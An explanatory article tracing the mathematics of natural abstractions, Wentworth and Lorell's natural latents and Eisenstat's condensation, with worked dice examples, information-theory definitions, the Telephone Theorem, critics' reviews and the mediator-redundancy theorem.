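# Natural Abstractions, Natural Latents and Condensation: Mathematical Theories of Concepts for Interpretability and Alignment

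## Why two learners might or might not share concepts

Natural abstractions, natural latents and condensation are mathematical theories of concepts, meant to state when two learners of the same world, whether people, AI systems or idealised reasoners, must form the same concepts. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (building AI systems that do what people intend), began this line of work in 2020 and later developed it with David Lorell into the theory of natural latents. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published condensation, a separate theory with much the same aim.

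These theories use probability and information theory, but much of the interest in them comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Anyone who searches a network for its representation of deception, for example, has to assume that something in the network corresponds to the human concept. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that such a counterpart usually exists, because many different learners in the same environment come to use roughly the same abstractions.

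### Same predictions, different insides

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, pose the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The two models make identical predictions, but their internal variables may still be unrelated.

An example with two dice shows how. A bag holds one die that lands high (4, 5 or 6) with probability 3/4 and another that lands high with probability 1/4. Someone draws a die unseen, rolls it twice, and reports each roll as high or low. The two reports are the observed variables. The identity of the die is a latent variable, or latent, which is an unobserved variable that a model posits to explain the observed ones. With an ordinary die of unknown bias, the latent would be a list of six probabilities, but the reasoning would be the same. The set of latents that a learner uses is its ontology.

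Alice models the bag. Two highs have probability 9/16 with the first die and 1/16 with the second, so she expects them 5/16 of the time. She gives two lows 5/16 as well, and each mixed result 3/16. Bob doesn't know about the bag. He thinks the first roll is equally likely to be high or low, and that a hidden switch then makes the second roll repeat the first with probability 5/8 and reverse it otherwise. His four probabilities are the same as Alice's, so repeating the game will never favour either model. Yet Bob's switch is independent of Alice's die. Both dice produce matching rolls with probability 5/8, so knowing the switch's position wouldn't help Alice work out which die was drawn.

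Longer runs with the same die would rule out this model of Bob's, but the general problem would remain. He could instead use a rule that computes the odds of each roll from the tally of earlier rolls, without representing the die.

Philosophers know the problem through W. V. O. Quine, whom Wentworth and Lorell cite. Quine proposed in 1975 that every scientific theory has a rival which fits the same observations, contradicts it, and isn't a mere change of terminology. The last condition rules out trivial rivals, as Johannesson (2022) explains in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book will contradict the old one, yet Quine granted that the man in the street would see one theory with two names exchanged. Quine left his thesis open, but Johannesson proves it, under several ways of making its terms precise,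 for consistent theories that posit infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list.

Two models' latents differ only in terminology if an invertible function maps one to the other. For example, Alice may label her dice A and B while a colleague labels them 0 and 1. Bob's switch differs from the die in more than terminology, because no function turns the switch into the die.

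Quine also argued, more radically, that there is no fact about which translation is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits everything the speaker will later assent to or deny, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one, such as an ear.

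The mathematical theories respond to this mainly by adding conditions that rule out the rivals, not by refuting it. For example, Wentworth and Lorell require that the two agents agree on how to divide the world into observed parts, and that each agent's latent account for all the dependence between those parts. Bob's switch fails the second requirement because, even once he knows its position, the first roll still determines the second. Most of the argument about these theories is over how much such conditions assume and whether real learners meet them.

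### Why agreement looks common anyway

People seem to avoid this problem most of the time. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal essay on Wentworth and Lorell's theory, illustrates this by counting the possible rules for deciding whether an image contains a dog. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Each rule answers yes or no for every image, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules. A learner with no preference among the rules would need on the order of 2^8,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one, whereas people need about one to five.

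If each example ruled out half the candidate meanings of a word, five examples could single out one meaning from only 32. A helpful teacher can pick examples that rule out more than half, but there are so many more than 32 possible meanings that this hardly matters. Learners must therefore rule out nearly all of them before anyone points at a dog and says "dog". The essay's explanation is that people notice statistical patterns in the world that other people also notice, even though they have met different dogs.

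The arithmetic shows that learners start with a short list of candidates, but not where the list comes from. Similar brains would explain human agreement about as well as similar surroundings would. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's approach, acknowledges that humans have much the same cognitive structure, living conditions and training, and leaves open how far their agreement extends to other kinds of agent. It also ties latents to an environment. Aliens who had never seen Earth might lack even our best-founded concepts of what is on it, and a language model that learns mostly from text learns in a very different environment from a toddler.

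People's agreement on concepts is also limited. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues observe that many social and legal conflicts depend on disagreements about meaning. They use people's similarity ratings and feature judgements to estimate how many variants of a common concept a population holds.

Neural networks are a better test of whether learners share concepts than other people are, because their machinery differs from a brain's. Wentworth and Lorell cite structure inside networks that humans can recognise and signs that separately trained networks converge. They take convergence to be the default "to at least a large extent", but they support this for networks with only three citations, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established fact.

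### Measuring information in bits

All of these theories count information in bits, and the dice will do to define each quantity.

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, an introduction to Eisenstat's theory, motivates the logarithm this way: two storage devices side by side have as many joint settings as the product of their separate settings, yet two notebooks ought to hold twice as much as one, and logarithms turn products into sums. The entropy H(X) of a variable is the average information in its outcomes:

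H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

For one roll of the die that favours high, this gives ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4, or about 0.81 bits. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that no code can record outcomes in fewer bits on average than their entropy, so entropy also measures how short a description can get. Demski illustrates this with a bird-watcher who saves ink by writing down the species only when the bird isn't a starling. The joint entropy H(X₁, X₂) is the same sum over pairs of outcomes, and for Alice's two rolls it is 1.95 bits.

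Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y after one learns X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y. Before any roll, Alice has 1 bit of uncertainty about which die, Λ, she has. One roll shifts her odds from even to three to one, which still leaves H(Λ|X₁) at 0.81 bits. Ten rolls of the same die would reduce the average uncertainty to about 0.16 bits. When theorists say that one learner's latent is "approximately a function" of another's, they mean that the conditional entropy of the first latent given the second is small.

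Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). One roll carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the die. The first roll carries only 0.046 bits about the second, because it gives information about the second only by giving information about the die. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Once Alice knows the die, seeing one roll doesn't reduce her uncertainty about the other, so the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is zero.

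The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per outcome that a code needs if it is designed for Q but the outcomes follow P. Assuming that high and low are equally likely, when the die actually favours high, adds 0.19 bits per roll. The reverse mistake adds 0.21 bits, so the order of P and Q matters.

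A Bayes net is a diagram of variables and arrows that stands for a factorisation. To read one, multiply together the probability of each variable given the variables that point to it (its parents). The diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂ stands for

P(Λ, X₁, X₂) = P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ)

and so the probability of drawing the die that favours high and then rolling two highs is ½ × ¾ × ¾ = 9/32. Wentworth and Lorell use these diagrams as equations. A distribution satisfies a diagram if it factors in the way shown, and the diagram may contain more arrows than the distribution needs: two wholly independent rolls would satisfy this one too.

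The same notation covers approximate claims. A distribution satisfies a diagram to within ε bits if the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product that the diagram prescribes is at most ε. For example, a diagram that shows the two rolls with no die and no arrows treats them as independent, and its error is their mutual information, 0.046 bits. Wentworth and Lorell also write Y ← X → Y, with the same variable at both ends, to express that X determines Y. The error of that diagram is H(Y|X). For Λ ← X₁ → Λ, this is again 0.81 bits, because one roll gives little information about the die. Leftover dependence and imperfect recovery are both measured in bits, so the two errors can be added in proofs.

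### Features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as the presence of a dog. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers more often look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. A layer can hold more such directions than it has units, as long as only a few are active at once.

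A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer list of non-negative numbers f₁, f₂, …, one for each candidate feature. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction of fixed length and adds up the results to form a copy, â. In the standard form, training minimises

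‖a − â‖² + c(f₁ + f₂ + …)

which is the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on total feature activity, with c setting the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero on any given input. A person can then look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

Suppose that two units both have activity 2. The autoencoder could rebuild the vector (2, 2) exactly from two features, one per unit, each with activity 2, for a total of 4. It could also rebuild the vector exactly from one feature that points along the diagonal, with activity of about 2.83. The penalty favours the diagonal feature because its total is lower, but the original network may not use that feature. A different penalty or a longer list of candidate features can also produce different results.

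Alice and Bob's problem also arises when researchers look for concepts inside a neural network. Accurate reconstruction doesn't settle which internal variables to look for. Sparsity is a sensible guess about how concepts show up in activations, but it would be good to have a reason for it or for something better. Demski suggests treating the activations as the observed variables and applying condensation to them.

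### What "concept" means here

In these theories, a concept is a piece of information that a model uses as a unit. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes concepts as small chunks of a model that fit together to represent a complex world. A concept can be as specific as one particular ball, which a viewer infers from the light reaching the eye (*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*). Philosophers have mostly asked other questions, such as whether concepts are mental representations, abilities (like telling cats from other things) or abstract objects (like the meanings of words). They also dispute whether concepts are composed of the terms that define them, as "bachelor" is supposedly composed of "unmarried" and "man" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Concepts*, 2005). Cognitive scientists study how people form concepts and reason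 with them, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. The mathematical theories don't require consciousness, and they ignore how a brain or a network stores the information. They count two variables as the same concept if each determines the other.

The division into chunks often looks arbitrary. Gillen and Chiang grant that it can depend on the range of models a learner considers, its prior beliefs and the details of its implementation, though some concepts seem less sensitive to these factors. A theory of these more stable concepts needs conditions for latents to satisfy. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat wants the conditions to be general enough that such latents exist for interesting data, yet narrow enough to make them approximately unique. The theory therefore has to explain which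 latents a learner should posit to account for what it observes, and when a learner built differently will posit the same ones.

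## 2020–2023: abstraction as information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's first proposal, developed in a series of posts from 2020, was that learners should represent part of a system by an abstraction, a summary that keeps everything useful for predicting distant parts and drops the rest. For example, a gear consists of a vast number of vibrating atoms, but to predict what happens at the other end of a gearbox we need only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. The vibration of a single atom has no predictable effect there.

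In symbols, let X be the full details of one part and Y the details of a part far away. A function f gives an adequate summary of X if

P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X))

Statisticians call such an f(X) a sufficient statistic of X for predicting Y. Once we know f(X), the rest of X gives no more information about Y, so I(X;Y|f(X)) = 0. X itself is always sufficient, so the abstraction is the smallest sufficient summary.

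*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) applies this to electronics. An engineer can ignore the individual molecules in a resistor and use one rule, that voltage equals current times resistance. This works because, given that rule, the motions of the molecules are independent of the motions of molecules in distant parts of the circuit. Noise in between wipes out all other information. Chaos does much the same over time. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any slight uncertainty about their starting positions grows until we have no idea where they are, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. The ideal gas law needs only summary quantities like these.

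This gives learners with different aims a reason to share concepts, because most of what any of them cares about is far from any given object. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction but can ignore how each of its hairs moves, and the same would be true of almost any other animal nearby.

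Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had earlier pursued a similar idea, gives a cleaner example. Suppose we have to predict the velocity of particle number 57 in a box of gas after a very long time. A mind that knew the exact starting state and could simulate every collision would get the right answer. Everyone else, however clever, can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends only on the average energy. Being a bit smarter doesn't reveal a better quantity to use, so a superintelligence and a physics student would both use energy. The hope is that concepts like "tree" and "window" are at least roughly like this.

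### Three claims and a plan to test them

Wentworth wanted the theory partly for a larger project on agency, which he discussed, with bacteria and financial markets as examples, in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview. The 2021 post splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
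- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. To test them, he planned to simulate something realistic in low-level detail, compute what information matters at a distance, and check whether that information is low-dimensional and whether people would recognise it. He regards convergence as more mathematical. Ideally, theorems would establish which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, but he expected to need experiments just to find out what the theorems should state. He planned to train predictors or agents in simulated environments with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the trained systems.

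He called the end product an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard format. The final test would be to run it on the real world and see whether it returned objects and concepts that people recognise.

In 2021 nobody had the tools for even the early steps. For example, fully describing how the state of the wood in one leg of a chair relates to the state of the wood in another takes a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of patches of wood. With ten possible states per patch and a hundred patches, the table would have 10^100 entries. Wentworth first tried linear approximations, which didn't work. Much of his mathematics from these years was a search for a shorter way to write down such relationships.

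The everyday evidence for abstractability is good. Wentworth argues in a set of slides that something like abstractability must hold fairly often for science to work as it does. Billions of variables could conceivably affect a sled's speed, from the sled's weight to the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen gives a consistent speed.

But this is weaker evidence for convergence. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", and took competing scientific schools as a sign that the unique version is false. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a journey by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge. The navigators had extreme difficulty with the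 bird's-eye maps that modern sailors use, even though both groups had the same kind of brain and were doing the same job on the same ocean.

Wentworth replied in that discussion that needs do affect which abstractions a mind uses (a tribe on an equatorial island will have no concept of snow), but that the possible natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. Two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow therefore have the same one, and a few examples are enough to point to it. This view is compatible with the navigators example if both sets of concepts are natural abstractions. But the hypothesis then predicts less, since it leaves open which natural abstractions an unfamiliar mind will use.

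### The Telephone Theorem

In August 2021 Wentworth published a theorem about what survives over long distances. He named it after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The setting is a chain of variables

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. M₀ might be the temperature of a toaster, and the later variables the states of successive layers of air between the toaster and a distant thermometer. Physical influence is local, so it has to pass through every layer. Such a layer is a Markov blanket: once we know its state, the two sides of it are independent.

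According to the theorem, the information that Mₙ carries about M₀ approaches a limit as n grows, and whatever remains in the limit belongs to a conserved quantity. That is, there are functions fₙ such that, in the limit,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) and P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|fₙ(Mₙ))

The first equation means that neighbouring variables give exactly the same value for the quantity. The second means that the quantity contains all the information about M₀ that remains in Mₙ, and the rest is lost.

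Suppose the original message is two independent, fair random bits. Every player copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1. Each step multiplies the second bit's advantage over a random guess by 0.8, so after n steps it matches the original with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. It carries 0.53 bits of information about the original after one step and 0.08 after five. After ten steps it matches 55.4% of the time and carries about 0.008 bits, and after twenty it carries about 0.0001. The first bit always carries 1 bit, so the message's total information about the original falls from 2 bits towards 1, and the first bit is the conserved quantity.

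The proof is short. Information about M₀ can't increase along the chain, because each variable learns about M₀ only through the one before it. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off, and late steps lose almost nothing. Now imagine a step that loses exactly nothing. Then, for any values of Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ that can occur together,

P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁)

The first equality holds because the chain passes through Mₙ, and the second because Mₙ adds no information about the original message once Mₙ₊₁ is known. The probability distribution over original messages is therefore the same whether we compute it from Mₙ or Mₙ₊₁, so we can take it as f. In the example, this distribution assigns probability 1 to the copied bit's actual value and nearly 1/2 to each value of the noisy bit.

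Information can survive many imperfect steps if the losses shrink fast enough. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an original, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. Along any one line of descent the errors build up, reaching a standard deviation of about 3.2σ after ten generations, so no single string conserves the length. The average length of a generation is still conserved in the limit, because it barely changes with each new generation once there are many strings. The standard deviation of its total error never exceeds σ.

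Wentworth was enthusiastic about the theorem because looking for conserved quantities means solving equations, which is much easier than computing the enormous integrals that the direct approach requires. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the theorem shows much less than his enthusiasm implied. Part of it is nearly automatic, since a quantity that only falls and can't go below zero has to level off. The f in the proof is a probability distribution over every possible original message, which may be as unwieldy as the message and doesn't help in finding something short and usable like energy or average length. The theorem also concerns ever more distant layers from one fixed starting point, which doesn't establish that one small summary of an object is enough to predict everything far from it.

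### What a short summary implies about a distribution

Even given the right summary, the distribution of the low-level details could be too complicated to work with. Wentworth hoped to rule this out by extending a theorem from the 1930s.

*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, a post of his from 2021, starts with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. However many numbers we draw, two summary figures, the estimated mean and the estimated variance, contain everything the data reveal about the distribution's true mean and variance. Most distributions don't allow this. As *KPD is a weak obstruction* recounts, R. A. Fisher introduced sufficient statistics around 1920, and three authors then independently found a limit on when short ones exist. One of them was Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*. The result is known as the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It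 covers independent samples from one distribution with an unknown parameter θ. A summary whose length stays fixed as the samples pile up exists only if the distribution has the form

P(x|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) h(x) exp(u₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + uₖ(θ)gₖ(x))

Distributions of this form make up the exponential families. The functions g₁ to gₖ compute features of a sample, the functions u₁ to uₖ give each feature a weight that depends on θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply the probabilities of many samples, the features add, so their k totals are all we need from the samples to infer θ. For Alice's dice there is one feature, which equals 1 for a high roll and 0 for a low one. Its total is the number of high rolls, so Alice can forget the order of the rolls.

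The theorem also requires that the range of possible values not depend on θ, a condition that a commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* noticed was missing from the post. For example, if samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest sample contains all the information in the data about θ, but this distribution isn't in an exponential family.

Wentworth's generalised version drops the requirement that the samples be independent and alike. The variables X₁, …, Xₙ may influence one another, as long as their joint distribution is a product of factors that each involve only a few variables, as in a sparse Bayes net. Suppose that a summary much shorter than n captures everything the variables reveal about the parameters Θ. Then

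P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) h(X) exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(X)) × (a few exceptional factors)

where each gᵢ looks only at the few variables in its own factor. If the summary is short and the factors are small, the exceptions involve few of the variables. One could then store an abstraction as a list of features and weights instead of a table with 10^100 entries.

Soares objected that the theorem assumes what needs explaining. For the theorem to be useful, both Θ, the information that makes distant parts independent, and the summary of what we observe about Θ have to be small, and a small Θ doesn't guarantee a small summary. A standard counterexample is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its centre is a single number, but no summary shorter than the full sorted list of measurements keeps all their information about that centre. Soares wanted to know when and why short summaries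 exist in the real world. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap in his theorems, and that he had kept failing to distinguish Θ from the summary.

### Redundancy in place of distance

In the Telephone Theorem, which quantity is conserved depends on how we divide the system into layers. Wentworth's 2022 *Abstractions as Redundant Information* avoids this by defining abstractions as information repeated in many parts of the system, rather than information that survives at a distance. It starts from the question of what makes "pencil" a good concept. Someone who doesn't know that pencils are usually wood around a graphite core can learn this from any of a great many pencils, then use it to predict what the others contain. Likewise, we can learn how fast a gear is spinning from any small patch of it, but we can't learn the velocity of a particular atom from a distant patch.

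The definition imagines a procedure. Start with values for all the variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others. Repeat this indefinitely. If X⁰ stands for the original values and X^∞ for the values after endless resampling, the redundant information is

I(X⁰; X^∞)

The procedure is Gibbs sampling. Statisticians usually want the samples to become independent of the starting point quickly, but Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that is never lost.

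Suppose a hundred variables each contain the same shared bit and a private coin flip. Resampling one variable given the others replaces its private flip but preserves the shared bit, because the other ninety-nine still contain it. Once we have resampled every variable, all hundred original flips are lost and the shared bit remains, so 1 of the original 101 bits is redundant.

A bit shared by only two of the hundred variables would also survive, which makes the criterion too weak for a theory of widely useful concepts. Jenner and colleagues suggest resampling several variables at a time in practice, so that only information with many copies survives.

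Wentworth also argued that the new definition covers the old one. Resampling one variable disturbs at most one layer of a telephone chain, and the layers beyond it still hold the conserved quantity, so anything that survives down the chain should also survive resampling. A third definition from the same period takes the abstraction to be the minimal latent, the smallest variable that makes X₁, …, Xₙ independent of one another given its value. Knowing all the variables but one also makes the whole set independent, because only one is left unknown. The minimal latent must therefore be recoverable from the known variables. This should hold whichever variable we leave out, so the minimal latent should survive resampling too.

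It is encouraging that three plausible definitions pick out the same information, but the arguments for this are sketches. Jenner and colleagues had not formalised the argument about telephone chains and were not sure it could be proved. Wentworth had also expected to show that, given the redundant information, the variables would again form a sparse network, so that his generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem would apply to them. His proof was wrong, and he told the reviewers he thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

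### The 2023 reviews and Wentworth's replies

By 2023 Wentworth had spread the theory across many informal posts, and readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Jenner and colleagues began by separating two ideas that people often conflated. The first, which they called the universality hypothesis, is the core of the natural abstraction hypothesis: many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second, the redundant information hypothesis, is that functions of redundant or conserved information describe those abstractions well. Either could be true without the other. AI systems might share our concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, or redundancy might be a good mathematical quantity that real learners don't track.

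They split these further, into nine claims in all, which shows that redundancy alone doesn't determine which quantities are concepts. A gear's rotational velocity ω and its temperature T are both redundant, but so is the mixture ω^α·T^β for any numbers α and β. Nobody uses such mixtures as concepts, and the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete is needed to explain why ω and T are preferred.

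The reviewers also wrote out formal statements and proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, with some regularity conditions still to settle for the latter. Nobody had done this in the year and a half or so that both theorems had been public. The two results are therefore sound as mathematics, but the reviewers objected that they don't support the main claims. No theorem showed that any class of learner acquires natural abstractions, or that such abstractions are discrete. The mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once and had no way to divide it into separate concepts.

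There was also no theorem showing that the summaries are low-dimensional. If every player in the telephone game copied a million bits perfectly, the conserved quantity would be a million bits long. Wentworth had nevertheless described the claim that low-dimensional summaries suffice at a distance as "basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet dealt with their dimension. The reviewers replied that the claim was entirely about dimension. Wentworth conceded this and wrote that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from his intuitions about physics that exact conservation would in practice leave only a few quantities, which is arguably false in general.

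The reviewers also objected that every version of the theory depends on how we divide the world into variables. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so each particle's position gives some information about the other's. We could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles, and then the redundancy can vanish. For example, if the positions are jointly normal with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, they have about 1.2 bits of mutual information, while the centre of mass and the displacement have none.

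Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division into variables, because influence is local. He argued that no learner would naturally build one variable out of five far-apart patches of space, and that redescribing the contents of a single patch makes no difference. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, because it is entirely reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and this description mixes all of them together. Even if we allow only local changes of description, many overlapping ones add up to a global change. The reviewer seems right that locality, as Wentworth stated it, doesn't settle how to choose the variables, so the theory still relies on an agreed list of observed ones.

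Information theory also doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose one learner stores X and another stores a version scrambled by such a function, with no information lost. Every definition above counts them as having the same abstraction, even though neither people nor machines could in practice translate the scrambled version back. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he had been working mainly on how minds represent abstractions for the past month.

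The two sides disagreed more about method. The reviewers thought that Wentworth should state his claims more precisely once he had introduced them. He answered that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality, and that academic habits make work easy to defend at the expense of finding things out. One reviewer shared some of his distrust of academia but still thought that more precision would have led Wentworth to true results faster. The missing dimension episode supports the reviewer, since a precise statement of the claim would have immediately shown what was unproven.

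The lack of experiments worried the reviewers more, because Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical. In April, September and December 2021, he had been optimistic about running tests soon, but nearly two years after he announced the project there had been no major ones. Other researchers were already comparing the features of separately trained networks, with mixed results. For example, networks with the same architecture and training data order had learned different representations on one family of algebraic tasks. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory, not to build an impressive case for it. The reviewers also doubted parts of the argument that the theory would help alignment, though they were glad that someone was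 working on it.

Both Soares and the reviewers objected to the theory's reliance on infinity. The Telephone Theorem describes only what happens in the limit of infinite distance. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases all information about the gear before it reaches another galaxy. The reviewers think that most interesting abstractions are also lost at great distances, and that the useful questions are about intermediate distances, such as whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend gradually.

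Soares had tried to apply Wentworth's resampling theorem to windows, since one might guess a window's width or tint from other windows. In exchanges with Wentworth, he established that the theorem works only for infinitely many variables, and that the infinite case can differ from the limit of larger and larger finite cases. Since there are only finitely many windows, he asked what one could learn about them from the theorem.

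The mismatch is severe for Alice's dice. Suppose she rolls her die a million times and we resample the rolls one by one. However lopsided the other rolls are, each new roll has at least a 1/4 chance of coming out either way. Any sequence can therefore turn into any other, and endless resampling erases all information about which die she had. The redundant information is exactly zero, as it would be for two rolls. With infinitely many rolls, the others always reveal the die with certainty, so every new roll comes from that same die and the redundant information is 1 bit. The definition clearly misses something in the finite case, where the information about the die would take unimaginably long to disappear.

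Soares thought Wentworth had good intuitions and that someone could plausibly repair the theorem, but he considered the technical results oversold. His charitable reading was that Wentworth had presented them as merely suggestive, but Wentworth rejected it. Soares also guessed that any notion of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows would include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would largely determine which ones it used.

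Wentworth agreed with his critics about infinity. He told Jenner and colleagues that finite approximations were clearly the right way to go, and that he had kept his proofs rough because he didn't yet know how to handle them. In May 2023, he proposed a possible replacement for the Telephone Theorem, his main foundation for about a year and a half, in *The Lightcone Theorem*. His fuller answer on approximation was the theory of natural latents, which he went on to develop with Lorell. Its conditions apply to as few as two variables and need only hold to within a stated number of bits.

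## 2023–2025: natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell published a first version of the theory of natural latents in December 2023 and reworked it several times over the next two years. The version in their paper of September 2025 is the simplest. In it, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂|Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂|Mᴮ)

where Mᴬ is Alice's model and Mᴮ is Bob's. They may disagree about everything else in the world. Alice explains the observed variables with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob explains them with a latent Λᴮ. Alice would like a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, although she doesn't know which latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell worked out what her latent must be like for her to have that guarantee.

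Each observed variable can be as large as we like. With Alice's dice, X₁ could be the first fifty rolls of the die she drew from the bag and X₂ the next fifty. The latent is still which of the two dice she drew.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between the observed variables if they are independent of one another once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ)

With more observed variables, the right-hand side has one factor for each. The approximation error is a KL divergence, as for any Bayes net. For two observed variables, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

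The identity of Alice's die mediates exactly. Bob's switch, his latent for two single rolls, has an error of a full bit.

A latent can easily satisfy mediation by including too much information. The complete record of the first fifty rolls, X₁, mediates because once we know X₁, learning X₂ can't tell us anything more about it. The die's identity combined with tomorrow's weather also mediates.

A latent is redundant if we can work it out from each observed variable on its own. In the exact case, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

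Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In the approximate case, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) must both be at most some small error ε. Wentworth and Lorell call a redundant latent a "redund", such as the colour of a bike in a picture, which we can tell from any small patch of the bike. The identity of Alice's die is far from redundant when X₁ and X₂ are single rolls, but a batch of fifty rolls leaves only about 0.0003 bits of uncertainty about it.

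Redundancy is easy to get by putting too little into the latent. A latent that never varies is perfectly redundant and perfectly useless.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error. Mediation requires it to include everything the observed variables share, even partly, and redundancy excludes anything they don't share fully.

Few distributions meet both conditions exactly. If f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), then X₁ and X₂ obey a strict constraint, and mediation requires them to be independent given that shared value. Alice's rolls obey no such constraint. Any fifty results can follow any other fifty, so only a constant is exactly redundant, and a constant doesn't mediate. The same fact made Wentworth's earlier definition by endless resampling unusable, but it matters little here because the conditions need only hold approximately. With a hundred rolls split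 into two batches of fifty, the die's identity is a natural latent to within 0.0003 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the interesting cases to be approximate. Some distributions have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The theory rests on one theorem. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. We can picture Λ as the only pipe connecting X₁ and X₂. If both ends contain the information Λ′, it must have gone through the pipe, so we can also find it there.

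The proof of the exact case takes a few lines. Redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) and also Λ′ = f₂(X₂). Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given Λ too. But both of these are Λ′, which makes Λ′ independent of itself given Λ. For any value a,

P(Λ′ = a|Λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = a and f₂(X₂) = a|Λ) = P(Λ′ = a|Λ)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once we know Λ, each value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible, and H(Λ′|Λ) = 0. With more than two observed variables, we can apply the same argument to any two of them.

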